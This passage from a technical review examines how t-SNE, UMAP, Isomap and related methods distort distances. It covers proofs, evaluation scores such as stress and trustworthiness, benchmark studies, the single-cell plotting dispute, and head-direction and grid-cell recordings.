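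The proof uses the invariance from the example above. Suppose all distances within clusters are 1 and all distances between clusters are 3, which gives a score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004. The similarities *p*ᵢⱼ stay the same, so t-SNE produces the same picture from the same starting positions. Bergam and colleagues applied this construction to a genetic dataset of 2,638 cells. The resulting "impostor" dataset had much weaker clusters, but its t-SNE picture was essentially indistinguishable from the original's.

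This is consistent with Linderman and Steinerberger, who define clusters by the similarities *p*ᵢⱼ rather than by distances. The original and the impostor have the same similarities, so both count as clustered by this definition. The theorem implies that we can't tell from the picture how strongly the clusters are separated, as measured in distances.

The invariance can also be useful. If each data point is moved a distance √(*C*/2) along an extra axis of its own, every squared distance grows by *C*. Independent noise in a space with thousands of dimensions has nearly this effect, since the noise in two points is almost perpendicular. Such an offset doesn't change t-SNE's output, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this may help it filter out noise. Discarding the offset is harmless if it is noise, but t-SNE cannot distinguish noise from a meaningful offset.

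A second theorem shows that any two pictures t-SNE can produce from *n* points, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. Such datasets are close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues perturbed the squared distances of a 200-point simplex by up to 1% and obtained strikingly different pictures. They chose the perturbations to change the picture, so ordinary noise may do less damage, but high-dimensional data often has nearly equal distances too.

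t-SNE also hides outliers. If one point lies far from all the others, the gap between it and the rest in the picture is at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, for large *n*, no matter how large the gap is in the data. (The bound uses 1 in place of the diameter if the diameter is smaller than 1.) The reason is again the local rescaling. Each point's probabilities must sum to 1, so a remote point keeps a total similarity of at least 1/(2*n*) to the others, which pulls it in. In practice Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 diameters.

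They tested both weaknesses on 2,225 BBC news articles from five topics, using sentence embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 "poison points", which draw similarity away from each article's own topic, could halve the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 outliers did not degrade the clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the existing structure.

More data improves Isomap's graph distances but does not remove t-SNE's distortion. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes earlier work in which the best t-SNE layouts, left unscaled, do not converge as the sample grows. The paper attributes the distortion of large distances to the fact that the data cannot be embedded isometrically in two or three dimensions. This explanation applies to a sphere but not to an open curve of years, whose distances t-SNE still distorts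 because of the similarities it uses.

Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma that any method embedding data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. "Almost all" here includes datasets with no low-dimensional structure, so the theorem does not rule out an accurate embedding of a simple manifold.

### The UMAP algorithm

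UMAP begins by finding the *k* nearest neighbours of each point, with *k* = 15 by default. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance from point *i* to neighbour *j*, and ρᵢ the distance to its nearest neighbour. UMAP gives each link a weight

$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

and chooses σᵢ so that the *k* weights sum to log₂ *k*. All other pairs get a weight of zero. McInnes and colleagues chose log₂ *k* on the basis of experiments.

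For example, if a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the nearest has weight exp(0) = 1. If the second has weight *t*, the third has weight *t*², and the rule gives 1 + *t* + *t*² = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. So *t* ≈ 0.414, and the weights are about 1, 0.414 and 0.171. If the neighbours are at 10, 20 and 30 instead, ρᵢ and σᵢ are both ten times as large, and the weights do not change. Neighbours at 101, 102 and 103 also give the same weights, because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest one.

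A link can have two weights, one from each end, and UMAP merges them with the rule *w*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ→ⱼ + *w*ⱼ→ᵢ − *w*ᵢ→ⱼ*w*ⱼ→ᵢ. If one end gives a weight of 0.414 and the other 0.171, the merged weight is 0.514. In the picture, the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them:

$$v_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

The user sets the constants *a* and *b* indirectly by choosing *min-dist*, the desired separation between close points in the picture. McInnes and colleagues call *min-dist* an essentially aesthetic parameter. The spacing of close neighbours in a UMAP picture therefore depends largely on the user's taste and does not measure how close they are in the data.

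According to McInnes and colleagues, UMAP then minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of similarities, which up to a constant is

$$-\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log v_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together, in proportion to their weight. The second pushes points apart, most strongly if they have no link.

### Why UMAP rescales, and the effect of uneven sampling

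The rescaling follows from UMAP's assumption that the points are evenly spread under the right metric, which is unknown in advance. Under that metric, regions of equal volume contain roughly equal numbers of points, so a ball that just contains a point's *k* nearest neighbours has roughly the same volume, and therefore the same radius, around every point. McInnes and colleagues prove that, if the metric is constant near a point, dividing ordinary distances from that point by the distance to its *k*-th neighbour approximates the geodesic distances. UMAP computes its weights with a smoother version of this division.

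The resulting "geodesic distance" differs from the one in the earlier sections, which adds up chord lengths in activation space. The two agree up to scale only if the sampling is uniform in activation space. For example, a curve might contain 100 activations, with 90 spread evenly over the first half and 10 over the second. Under a metric that makes the sample uniform, distance along the curve is proportional to the number of points passed, so the first half is nine times as long as the second. If a researcher adds 80 prompts whose activations fall in the second half, the two halves become equally long, although neither the model nor the curve has changed.

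UMAP enlarges densely sampled regions and contracts sparse ones. The density geometry of Wurgaft and colleagues does the opposite, counting steps as longer where activations are rare. UMAP's convention suits researchers who regard the sampling as part of the structure, for instance because they want common states to take up more space. It is a poor fit when prompt frequencies reflect only the researcher's choices.

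### The loss that UMAP in fact optimises

The weights in the example, 1, 0.414 and 0.171, are unequal, so they at least preserve the relative spacing of a point's neighbours. But *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that a shortcut in the optimisation makes UMAP lose most of this information too.

Computing the repulsion between all pairs would take too long for large datasets. Instead, each time UMAP pulls two linked points together, it pushes one of them away from *m* randomly chosen points, with *m* = 5 by default. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated the average effect of this procedure. The attraction has the intended weight *w*ᵢⱼ, but the repulsion has the weight

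$$r_{ij}=\frac{m(D_i+D_j)}{2n}$$

instead of 1 − *w*ᵢⱼ. Here *D*ᵢ is the total weight of the links at point *i*, which is typically close to log₂ *k*. With 10,000 points and default settings, the repulsion between two unlinked points is about 0.002 rather than 1. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and notes that the full repulsion would in practice be excessive.

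Once the repulsion is this weak, the similarity that minimises a pair's contribution to the loss is no longer *w*ᵢⱼ but

$$v_{ij}^*=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+r_{ij}}$$

If *r*ᵢⱼ is tiny, this target is almost 1 for every linked pair and 0 for every other pair. In a dataset of 10,000 points with *k* = 3, ignoring the merging step, the weights 1, 0.414 and 0.171 give targets of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.995. UMAP's loss therefore favours placing all three neighbours almost on top of the point, even though one was three times as far away as another.

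Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*. The largest repulsive weight was 0.0043, while the average under the stated loss should have been 0.9999. They then inverted the weights, giving the furthest of each point's 30 neighbours the highest weight and the nearest the lowest. The resulting picture was similar, and in their view arguably better. The picture seems to depend mostly on which points are neighbours, and very little on how far apart they are.

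They also used UMAP to make a two-dimensional layout of 1,000 points from a flat ring that was already two-dimensional. They started from the original positions, so UMAP could have left the points where they were, but it shrank the ring's width almost to nothing. Uneven density cannot explain this, because the sampling was uniform. The final layout had a stated loss of 70,235, which is worse than the 62,959 for a layout with every point infinitely far from the others. This is further evidence that UMAP does not minimise the stated loss.

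t-SNE and UMAP may also fail to preserve the order of a point's neighbours. *Differential rank preservation manifold learning* (2026) proves that t-SNE's loss and UMAP's stated loss penalise putting two neighbours in the wrong order only in proportion to the difference between their similarities to the point. UMAP's effective target similarities are nearly equal for all of a point's neighbours, so it does little to keep the nearest one nearest.

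These effects depend on the number of points. With *n* = 100, for example when there is one average activation for each year of a century, *r*ᵢⱼ is about 0.2 at default settings. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 then give targets of 0.84, 0.72 and 0.34, which still differ considerably. UMAP keeps more of the local spacing in datasets this small, but McInnes and colleagues warn that its other approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 points. They also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, particularly in small samples.

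It is less clear how much large-scale structure UMAP preserves. McInnes and colleagues argue that it preserves more than t-SNE, but they advise users who mainly care about large-scale structure to consider other methods. Kobak and Linderman, whom Damrich and Hamprecht cite, attribute the advantage to UMAP's starting layout, which it computes from eigenvectors of the neighbour graph. They found that t-SNE also preserves more large-scale structure when it starts from a similar layout. The long distances in a UMAP picture may therefore depend more on the starting positions than on the loss.

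UMAP shares many of t-SNE's weaknesses. Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell dataset and its impostor, and the two plots were similar except for the positions of the clusters. The impostor has the same ranking of distances as the original and therefore the same neighbour graph, which is nearly all that UMAP uses, according to Damrich and Hamprecht. UMAP was also highly unstable near the simplex, though it was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single poison point.

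### Repairs

Three proposals restore different parts of what UMAP and t-SNE discard. Narayan, Berger and Cho observed in 2021 that UMAP spreads out dense regions and over-contracts sparse ones. Their remedy, as Damrich and Hamprecht describe it, adds a term to the loss that rewards pictures with the right local density around each point. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers this method under the name densMAP. The method approximately restores the scale of each neighbourhood, so a cluster that is diffuse in the data should also look diffuse in the picture. It does not constrain the distance between two clusters or between far-apart points on the same curve.

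*IsUMap* (Joharinad, Fahimi and colleagues, 2025) combines UMAP's local units with Isomap's long-range distances. It divides the distances from each point to its neighbours by the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. It then merges the two values for each link, one from each endpoint, and finds shortest paths through the resulting graph. Finally, it computes coordinates with MDS, by default using a version that fits the distances directly rather than through an eigenvalue decomposition. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 get link lengths of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so do neighbours at 10, 20 and 30. IsUMap keeps the ratios between the lengths of a point's links, which UMAP mostly ignores, but still discards the local unit.

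IsUMap recovers geodesic distances under a rescaled metric. Joharinad and colleagues describe the rescaling as conformal, so its factor can vary from place to place. They illustrate it with a hemisphere that has more data points near the pole than near the equator. IsUMap drew a disk with evenly spread points, while Isomap kept the dense centre. UMAP also evened out the points but tore the surface in places. Isomap's picture is the closest of the three to the original distances. IsUMap works much like Isomap when its normalisation is turned off, and this setting is appropriate for anyone who wants distances in activation space.

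A third approach leaves the picture as it is and estimates how much it distorts each region. Perrault-Joncas and Meilă proposed this in 2013, and it applies to any smooth embedding, regardless of the algorithm. Suppose a small step *v* on a surface becomes a step *Jv* in a two-dimensional picture, where *J* is a matrix that varies from place to place. If *J* is invertible, a small step *u* in the picture has a true squared length of

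$$u^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}u$$

For example, if the picture doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, the matrix in the middle has diagonal entries 1/4 and 4. A horizontal step of length 1 in the picture corresponds to 0.5 on the surface, and a vertical one to 2. A researcher could in principle add up the corrected steps along a path to recover its original length, and so recover geodesic distances.

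*TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* (Sidarta-Oliveira, Domingos and Velloso) uses this estimate to show where two-dimensional maps of cells contract or expand. The estimate can correct stretching and squeezing, but not a collapse. Where UMAP flattens a ring's width to nothing, *JJ*ᵀ has no inverse, so the lost direction cannot be recovered. The estimate also doesn't help where an embedding tears the surface, as UMAP did with the hemisphere, because points on either side of the tear were neighbours in the data, and the gap between them in the picture matches no part of the surface.

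## Tests on data whose geometry is known

The theorems show that t-SNE and UMAP can distort distances, but rarely show by how much on a given dataset. To find out, researchers can run an algorithm on a shape whose true distances they know, such as a Swiss roll, and compare those distances with the ones in the output. The result depends heavily on how they score the comparison, and some popular scores do not test isometry at all.

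### Scores that compare distances

*Stress* measures the total error in the distances. If δᵢⱼ is the true distance between points *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is their distance in the picture, the *normalised stress* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2}}$$

Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024) show in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* that this score depends on the size of the picture. Shrinking any picture to a single point gives a stress of 1, and enlarging it raises the stress without limit. They compared MDS, t-SNE and a random layout on a standard dataset of flower measurements, and could produce all six possible rankings by resizing the pictures. The random layout had the lowest stress at more than nine times the original size.

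Their remedy is to multiply the distances in the picture by whichever constant gives the lowest stress. The square root of the resulting *scale-normalised stress* is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\left(\sum\delta_{ij}d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum\delta_{ij}^2\,\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

It is zero only if the picture is a scaled isometry.

*Worst-case distortion* is the largest value of *d*ᵢⱼ/δᵢⱼ divided by the smallest, so it equals 1 for a scaled isometry. It is stricter than stress because a single badly placed pair can make it large even when stress, which averages over all pairs, is low.

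Many studies instead report a correlation between the two sets of distances. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs (δᵢⱼ, *d*ᵢⱼ) are to a straight line, which need not pass through the origin. Suppose three points on a line have pairwise distances of 1, 2 and 3, and an algorithm places them at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, although the shortest distance has tripled and the longest has grown by only two thirds.

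Spearman's rank correlation, which Smelser and colleagues call Shepard goodness, compares only the order of the distances. It is also exactly 1 for Isomap's heptagon of weekdays, even though the heptagon stretches short distances much more than long ones.

All these scores also require choosing which distance to treat as true. Most use the straight-line distance in the original space, which penalises an algorithm for unrolling a curved shape. If an algorithm straightened the 10 cm semicircular wire perfectly, its ends would move from 6.4 cm to 10 cm apart, a 57% error when measured against the straight-line distance. A test of whether Isomap recovers geodesic distances has to use geodesic distances as the reference.

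### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Suppose points are spread uniformly along an interval of length 1, and a map stretches the interval by a factor that rises linearly from 0.5 at one end to 1.5 at the other. Equal small steps at the two ends differ in length by a factor of three after mapping, so the map is far from a scaled isometry. Yet the pairwise distances before and after mapping have a Pearson correlation of 0.976. If we square every position instead, the stretch factor rises from 0 to 2, and the correlation is 0.913.

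Both numbers follow from a short calculation. When the factor rises steadily from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*, the distance between two points is multiplied by the factor at their midpoint. Pairs with the same original distance have midpoints spread evenly around the centre, where the factor is 1, so their average distance does not change. The stretching only adds scatter around that average, and the correlation works out as

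$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2/5}}$$

Since *a* cannot exceed 1 without folding the interval, a steadily rising stretch factor cannot bring the correlation below 0.913. The scatter is small because the longest distances span most of the interval and so average over its stretched and compressed parts. Most of the variation among distances is the difference between distant and nearby pairs of points, which almost any order-preserving map retains.

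The logarithmic scale that fits GPT-2's years is far from even, but distances along a concept curve that followed it exactly would still have a correlation of 0.93 with calendar distances. A correlation this high is therefore good evidence that the years are in order but little evidence that they are evenly spaced. Comparing the lengths of individual steps would test the spacing.

### Scores that compare neighbours

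Other scores ignore distances and ask whether each point keeps its neighbours. *Recall* is the share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its *k* nearest in the picture. *Trustworthiness* penalises false neighbours more heavily if they were far away in the data:

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\left(r(i,j)-k\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of points, *U*ₖ(*i*) is the set of points among the *k* nearest to *i* in the picture but not in the data, and *r*(*i*, *j*) is *j*'s rank among *i*'s neighbours in the data. *Continuity* applies the same penalty to points that are among the *k* nearest in the data but not in the picture.

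Uneven stretching barely changes these scores. If a hundred points are evenly spaced on a line, starting at 0, and we square their positions, the last gap becomes 197 times as long as the first. Yet with *k* = 2, the points keep 199 of their 200 neighbours, and trustworthiness is above 0.999.

| Score | Value for a scaled isometry | Factor rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | Factor rises from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
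| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.976 | 0.913 |
| Scale-normalised stress (square root) | 0 | 0.128 | 0.250 |
| Worst-case distortion | 1 | 3 | unlimited |
| Two nearest neighbours kept (100 even points) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Recall can be low even when the errors in distance are small. If a point has hundreds of neighbours at almost the same distance, as often happens in high-dimensional data, an error of 1% can change most of its ten nearest neighbours.

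*Measure Before You Look* (2025) instead tests whether an embedding preserves local dimension. It estimates the number of dimensions around each point before and after embedding, and counts the point as faithful if the two values are similar. It uses three estimates: one from local tangent spaces, one called local intrinsic dimensionality, and the participation ratio. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals *m* if the variance is spread equally over *m* directions.

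On synthetic and biological data, the tangent-space estimate was the most sensitive to small-scale distortion. Local intrinsic dimensionality detected differences in regions of mixed density, and the participation ratio reflected the overall pattern of variance. These scores should detect a collapse like the one in which UMAP squeezed the flat ring almost to a line, but they cannot detect uneven stretching that leaves the dimension unchanged. For example, squaring every point in an interval stretches it unevenly, but the result is still one-dimensional.

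### What the synthetic comparisons found

On shapes with known geometry, UMAP often tears surfaces that should stay connected. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, ran it on a Swiss roll and never recovered the original plane. Depending on the number of neighbours, UMAP split the roll into separate pieces and scrambled nearby points, more so when the roll was tighter. Joharinad and colleagues saw a similar break in a 3,000-point Swiss roll with a hole. Their own method, IsUMap, unfolded the roll and kept the hole.

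A three-dimensional model of a mammoth is another common test. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that several popular methods split connected parts of the mammoth into false clusters. The t-SNE and UMAP pictures looked little like a mammoth. Joharinad and colleagues used 20,000 points from the same kind of model and judged that IsUMap preserved the body's shape and geodesic distances better than UMAP or Isomap.

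Tearing is a more serious failure than stretching, because a map that tears the data is not a homeomorphism. But these studies identify tearing mostly by eye. Joharinad and colleagues also relied on inspection for their hemisphere of 10,000 points, described earlier. Every flat picture of a hemisphere distorts it, and inspection can't settle which one distorts it least. The true distances have a simple formula, so it would be easy to compute a stress score comparing them with the distances in each picture.

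Where Joharinad and colleagues give scores, the ranking of the methods depends on the task. They ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on embeddings of handwritten digits, and UMAP's clusters matched the true digits best while Isomap's matched worst. On small colour photographs, a linear classifier did better with Isomap or IsUMap than with UMAP, over embeddings of 2 to 400 dimensions. Neither test measures how well a method preserves distances, and a method can do well at clustering because it exaggerates the gaps between groups.

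*The Manifold Density Function* (Holmgren, Quist et al., 2024) proposes a score that doesn't require knowing the true distances. The score counts the points within a given radius of each point, corrects for curvature, and compares the result with what a uniform sample would give. This is useful if the original sample was uniform. Otherwise, an algorithm that evens out the density, as UMAP is designed to do, could score well while changing the distances.

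Their illustration also shows the need to choose a suitable number of dimensions to reduce the data to. They reduced a ten-dimensional version of the Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side, to three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data linearly onto the directions of greatest variance, seemed by eye to do best, followed by Isomap. But no method could have succeeded completely, because a Klein bottle cannot fit in three dimensions without passing through itself.

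### A benchmark with nearly exact geometry

Swiss rolls are much simpler than real data, and nobody knows the exact geometry of most real data. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) tries to address both problems with families of images that are more complex than Swiss rolls but still have known geometry. One family contains simple shapes at every combination of size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position on a dense grid. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the images of one shape form a four-dimensional manifold. A second family contains images of 20 photographed objects, with three factors varied in the same way.

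Koulakis and Seibold generated the grid, so they know which images are neighbours along each factor. They subtract neighbouring images to estimate how fast and in what direction the images change along each factor. The inner products of these differences give the *metric*, which determines the length of any path on the manifold. They use further differences to compute curvature, volume and *reach*, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point in the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on it. The error in the curvature shrinks in proportion to the square of the grid spacing.

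On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, whose curvature is known, the grid-based estimates were much more accurate than those of a general-purpose method. This was true even though the general-purpose method was given the best radius for each point, which is impossible to choose without knowing the answer. The advantage comes from the grid, so it would disappear for an ordinary sample of activations. The grid-based approach also becomes impractical above four or five dimensions, and on a very fine grid the pixels introduce errors.

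One experiment tracked the image manifolds through the layers of a β-VAE, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. In deeper layers, the manifolds had higher curvature and smaller reach, meaning that they bent more sharply or came closer to touching themselves. Both changes make it harder to choose a safe radius for Isomap's neighbour graph.

Koulakis and Seibold did not run Isomap, t-SNE or UMAP, so their benchmark does not yet rank them. For a good test, a researcher could add up path lengths with its metric to get geodesic distances, run all three algorithms on a sample from its grid, and report stress and worst-case distortion. Arias-Castro and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a bent cube, but only for Isomap.

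### Whether the pictures are repeatable

When the true geometry is unknown, researchers can at least check whether a small change to the data changes the resulting plot. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) did this for nine dimensionality reduction methods, including Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP, on real tabular data such as word counts and gene activity. They repeatedly drew random subsets or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, then measured whether the points kept the same neighbours and whether a clustering algorithm assigned them to the same groups.

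For most methods and datasets, the neighbours were fairly unstable. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and the ranking depended on the measure. For example, a deep autoencoder, a type of neural network, kept neighbours most consistently but produced the least consistent clusters. Different methods agreed only moderately about the clusters, with an average adjusted Rand index mostly around 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

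Stability is much weaker evidence for a picture than instability is against it. Two different sets of neighbours cannot both be right, but an algorithm can make the same error every time. In a breast cancer dataset, no method's clusters corresponded to the known groups, yet the assignments were moderately stable.

### Starting layout and neighbourhood size

t-SNE and UMAP improve a starting layout step by step, so a comparison between them also compares their starting layouts unless the researcher holds these fixed. Kobak and Linderman, as noted earlier, trace UMAP's apparent advantage in large-scale structure to its starting layout. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024) likewise reports that the two algorithms perform similarly when they start from the same layout.

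Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, showed that when t-SNE starts from random positions, the arrangement of the clusters often depends strongly on the random seed. Starting from PCA coordinates improved the large-scale arrangement, and the final loss was no worse. Very different large-scale layouts can therefore have similarly low loss, and when t-SNE starts from PCA coordinates, the long distances in the picture come largely from PCA.

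UMAP shrank the flat ring described earlier even though it started from the correct positions, so a better starting point cannot fix every distortion. When the true coordinates are known, starting an algorithm from them is a simple way to tell whether an error comes from a poor starting point or from a loss that is lower for a distorted layout than for the true one.

The number of neighbours also affects the result. Kobak and Berens found that a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size, much larger than usual, helps preserve structure at intermediate scales. Chari and Pachter compared 5 and 50 neighbours in UMAP, and perplexities of 5 and 50 in t-SNE, on cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. Some groups of cells seemed unique to one growth condition at one setting but not at the other setting. A claim about distance should therefore hold over a range of settings.

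### The dispute over single-cell plots

The most detailed argument about what these pictures preserve comes from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of hundreds or thousands of genes. Biologists usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE or UMAP.

Chari and Pachter argue that the resulting plots are too distorted even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original space, using the *Jaccard distance*, which is the fraction of neighbours in the two lists that appear in only one. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, so the lists shared fewer than 14 neighbours on average. The ranking of distances between cell types in the plots also correlated poorly with the original ranking, at 0.4 or less.

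To test distances more directly, they found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which every pair was about equally far apart. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others. In the UMAP plot, both kinds of group were spread out in the same way, so a reader could not tell them apart. In this dataset and another, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups of cells rose by a factor of 4 to 200.

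Chari and Pachter attribute such distortion to the limits of two dimensions. They calculate that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This is a worst-case figure, since 10,000 points on a flat sheet need only two. A plane forces some distortion on equidistant groups, because at most three points in a plane can be equidistant. But eight equidistant points can be drawn as a regular heptagon and its centre, which makes the largest distance only 2.25 times the smallest. A 200-fold increase in a group this small therefore has other causes, such as the algorithm's loss and the need to place thousands of other cells in the same plot.

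The best-known argument in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" uses a neural network called Picasso, which arranges cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant, while trying to preserve their distances. The paper scores each plot by how well the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, correlate with the originals. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on the spread within types. The paper concludes that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary.

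Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores and accepted that two-dimensional plots distort distances. They objected that both scores measure only distances, while biologists mostly use the plots to find groups. They therefore tested whether a cell's neighbours in the plot belong to the same type as the cell. This was true more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA. Recall of the ten nearest neighbours was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two, but no method reached 40%.

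The labels used in this reply may favour methods that produce clusters, because the original researchers had assigned the cell types by clustering. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating cells with known types. PCA again preserved distances best, but only t-SNE and UMAP separated the true types. This is strong evidence against the claim that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as a plot made in the shape of an elephant.

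In the same reply, Lause and colleagues suggest, less convincingly, that high-dimensional distances are themselves unreliable and may not be worth preserving. Their evidence is that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original space. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw the same clear clusters for data with an arbitrarily small silhouette score, so a high score in the plot does not show that the original distances were wrong.

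The two teams also disagree about whether reducing the data to two dimensions loses information about cell type. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours and were consistently less accurate in two dimensions than in more. Lause and colleagues found similar or higher accuracy in two dimensions than in the full gene space, but they used ten neighbours and different datasets, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

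Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, not to Chari and Pachter's other examples. In one of these, two methods for merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but the UMAP plots showed thorough mixing for one method and clear separation for the other. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) also lists false trajectories and exaggerated differences between clusters among the known artefacts of such plots.

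Both teams advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis. They disagree about using them for exploration. Lause and colleagues defend this use, and their position is better supported, provided that researchers check each finding in the original space. A t-SNE or UMAP plot can suggest that a group exists, but neither team's evidence supports reading the distance between two groups from it. Both teams treated straight-line or similar distances between cells as the true distances, and neither tested Isomap, so their results don't establish how well any of these methods recovers geodesic distances in real data.

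## Tests on recordings from animal brains

Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once while a camera tracks an animal's location or heading. The neural activity at each moment is a point, and the tracking provides an independent measurement for that point. If an algorithm given only the neural activity produces a ring, researchers can check whether positions around the ring match the animal's heading.

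Tracking an animal measures distances between its headings or places, not between its neural states. If the algorithm's distances match the tracked ones, both the algorithm and the brain's code probably preserve distance. If they don't match, either the algorithm made an error or the brain's code spaces headings or places unevenly.

### The head-direction ring

Head-direction cells fire most when an animal faces a particular way. Theorists had long predicted that the joint activity of these cells lies on a ring. Chung and Abbott describe how neuroscientists discovered this ring in mammals with SPUD (spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding). SPUD counts the loops in the cloud of data points, fits a smooth closed curve through it, and labels each position on the curve by its distance along it. The label nearest to a data point is the estimate of the animal's heading, and no step uses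 the measured heading.

The recordings came from the thalamus of seven mice. One analysis used 37, 10 and 22 cells from three of the mice. The estimated heading closely matched the measured one, apart from its arbitrary starting point and direction. Because the estimated heading is a length along the ring, the match shows that the activity moves about equally far along the ring for each degree of turn. The result therefore concerns distance as well as topology and order.

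This check is also stricter than a correlation between pairwise distances. Suppose the activity moved three times as far per degree at one heading as at the opposite heading, with the distance per degree proportional to 1 + 0.5 cos θ. The estimate would then be wrong by up to 29°.

The researchers used Isomap to draw the ring and to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the curve, so they measured lengths in the reduced space. This reduction was optional, and with enough data the curve fitted better without it. They did not read the heading directly from Isomap's coordinates because, they argued, methods such as Isomap and t-SNE look for one global coordinate system and so need two coordinates for a one-dimensional ring. But *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* used the angle around an Isomap ring as a "virtual" heading for head-direction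 cells in another brain area, the postsubiculum. Plots of each cell's firing against heading were equivalent for virtual and measured headings, which suggests that Isomap preserved the order of the headings and roughly preserved their spacing.

The size of the ring can change, however. Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, recorded up to 255 thalamic cells at once in three mice while moving or removing a visual landmark. With a stable landmark, the activity formed a ring. When the landmark changed, the cells' total activity and the radius of the ring changed together. Two headings Δθ radians apart are *r*Δθ apart along a ring of radius *r*, so a fall in activity brings all headings closer together.

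Removing the landmark lowered the activity, but least when the mouse's internal sense of direction pointed towards the landmark's former position. The scale therefore probably varied around the ring in the dark, which would rule out a scaled isometry. The ring in Ajabi and colleagues' plots is weaker evidence than the one from SPUD, because they drew it with a neural network trained on the measured headings. But they calculated total activity directly from the recordings, so the change in activity does not depend on the plots.

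### The grid-cell torus

A grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which form a hexagonal lattice. Cells with the same spacing and orientation form a *module*. If a rat moves by one period of the lattice, the activity of the whole module returns to its starting point. One repeating tile of the floor therefore represents every state of the module, and joining the tile's opposite edges gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

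Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*). For one module of 149 cells, they reduced the activity to six dimensions with PCA and then to three with UMAP. The resulting picture resembled a torus, and the activity moved smoothly over it as the rat moved. They used 5,000 neighbours instead of UMAP's default of 15, so the default settings might not have produced this picture.

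They used *persistent cohomology*, which counts holes, instead of relying on the picture because, they say, UMAP doesn't make it easy to quantify topology or compare experiments. The method places a ball around each data point and gradually enlarges all the balls together. Gaps between balls close at small radii, while a large loop or cavity persists over a wide range of radii. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one cavity. A ring has one piece and one loop, and a sphere has one piece and one cavity.

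To find out how long a hole might persist by chance, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The shifts preserve each cell's firing pattern but destroy the coordination between cells. In all six modules, the four features of a torus persisted longer than any feature of the same kind in the shuffled data.

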